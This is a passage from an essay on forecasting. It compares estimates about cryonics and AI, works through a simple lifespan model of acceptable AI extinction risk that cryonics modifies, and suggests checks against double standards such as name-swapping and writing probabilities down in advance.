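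The commenters also disagreed about how expecting a catastrophe should affect spending on cryonics. One argued that such people have less reason to save for retirement, so they give up less by paying for cryonics. Another replied that a catastrophe would make both cryonics and retirement savings less valuable, and that a long holiday would be a better use of the money. Both arguments concern what else a person could do with the money, not the chance of revival, so two people with the same forecasts might reasonably make different choices.

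Cryonics can also affect what people think about AI. A 2026 post, *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, describes a simple model from Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Without AI, a person has about 40 years left to live. With a safe superintelligence, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years on average. If r is the chance that AI kills everyone, building it quickly increases the person's expected lifespan when

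(1 − r) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any r below about 97%. The simple model counts only the years that people alive today can expect, so it leaves out everyone who might be born later.

Suppose we add cryonics to this model, with a chance c that someone who dies without AI will later be revived and live another 1,400 years. Not building AI is now worth 40 + 1,400c years. If c is 5%, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 92%, and if c is 30%, it falls to 67%. The more confident people are in cryonics, the less reason they have to accept a dangerous AI for the sake of living longer. Yudkowsky has similarly told people who want to build AI quickly in the hope of living forever that signing up for cryonics would be better.

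### Tests for a double standard

People often choose a method after they know which answer they want. Forecasters can make this harder by writing down their rule, the reference class and the forecast event before calculating anything. They should then apply the same rule to both cryonics and AI. If taw had written down how to select failed prophecies and which predictions to ignore, others could have repeated the count and seen whether they also got zero.

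Forecasters can also test their consistency by swapping the names of the two technologies. A forecaster who finds "Nobody has ever done it, and its supporters have been announcing it too early for decades" a strong objection to cryonics should find it equally strong against human-level AI. The swap should change only the name and keep the relevant facts. "Test scores have risen every year" is true of AI and has no equivalent for reviving patients, so a forecaster could reasonably respond to that sentence differently in the two cases.

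The two forecasts should also be similarly detailed. Someone who splits cryonics into 24 steps but treats the arrival of AI as a single event could try splitting each into about eight steps. If either estimate changes a lot, it depended heavily on how they had divided the question.

Yudkowsky warns people not to use all their cleverness on arguments for doing nothing. His warning suggests another check, in which a forecaster lists every adjustment to each estimate and notes whether it was an increase or a reduction. Ten reductions for cryonics and ten increases for AI might all be justified, but the forecaster would have good reason to look for arguments for adjusting in the opposite direction.

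The last check is to write down a probability before considering what it would commit you to. Rabi told Fermi that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Yudkowsky suspects that Fermi would have said 1% if he had expected this reply. Likewise, someone who doesn't want to pay for cryonics may lower their estimate on learning that 5% would justify the cost, and someone who works on AI may do the same with the risk of a catastrophe. If they had already written the number down, they would have to give a reason for changing it.
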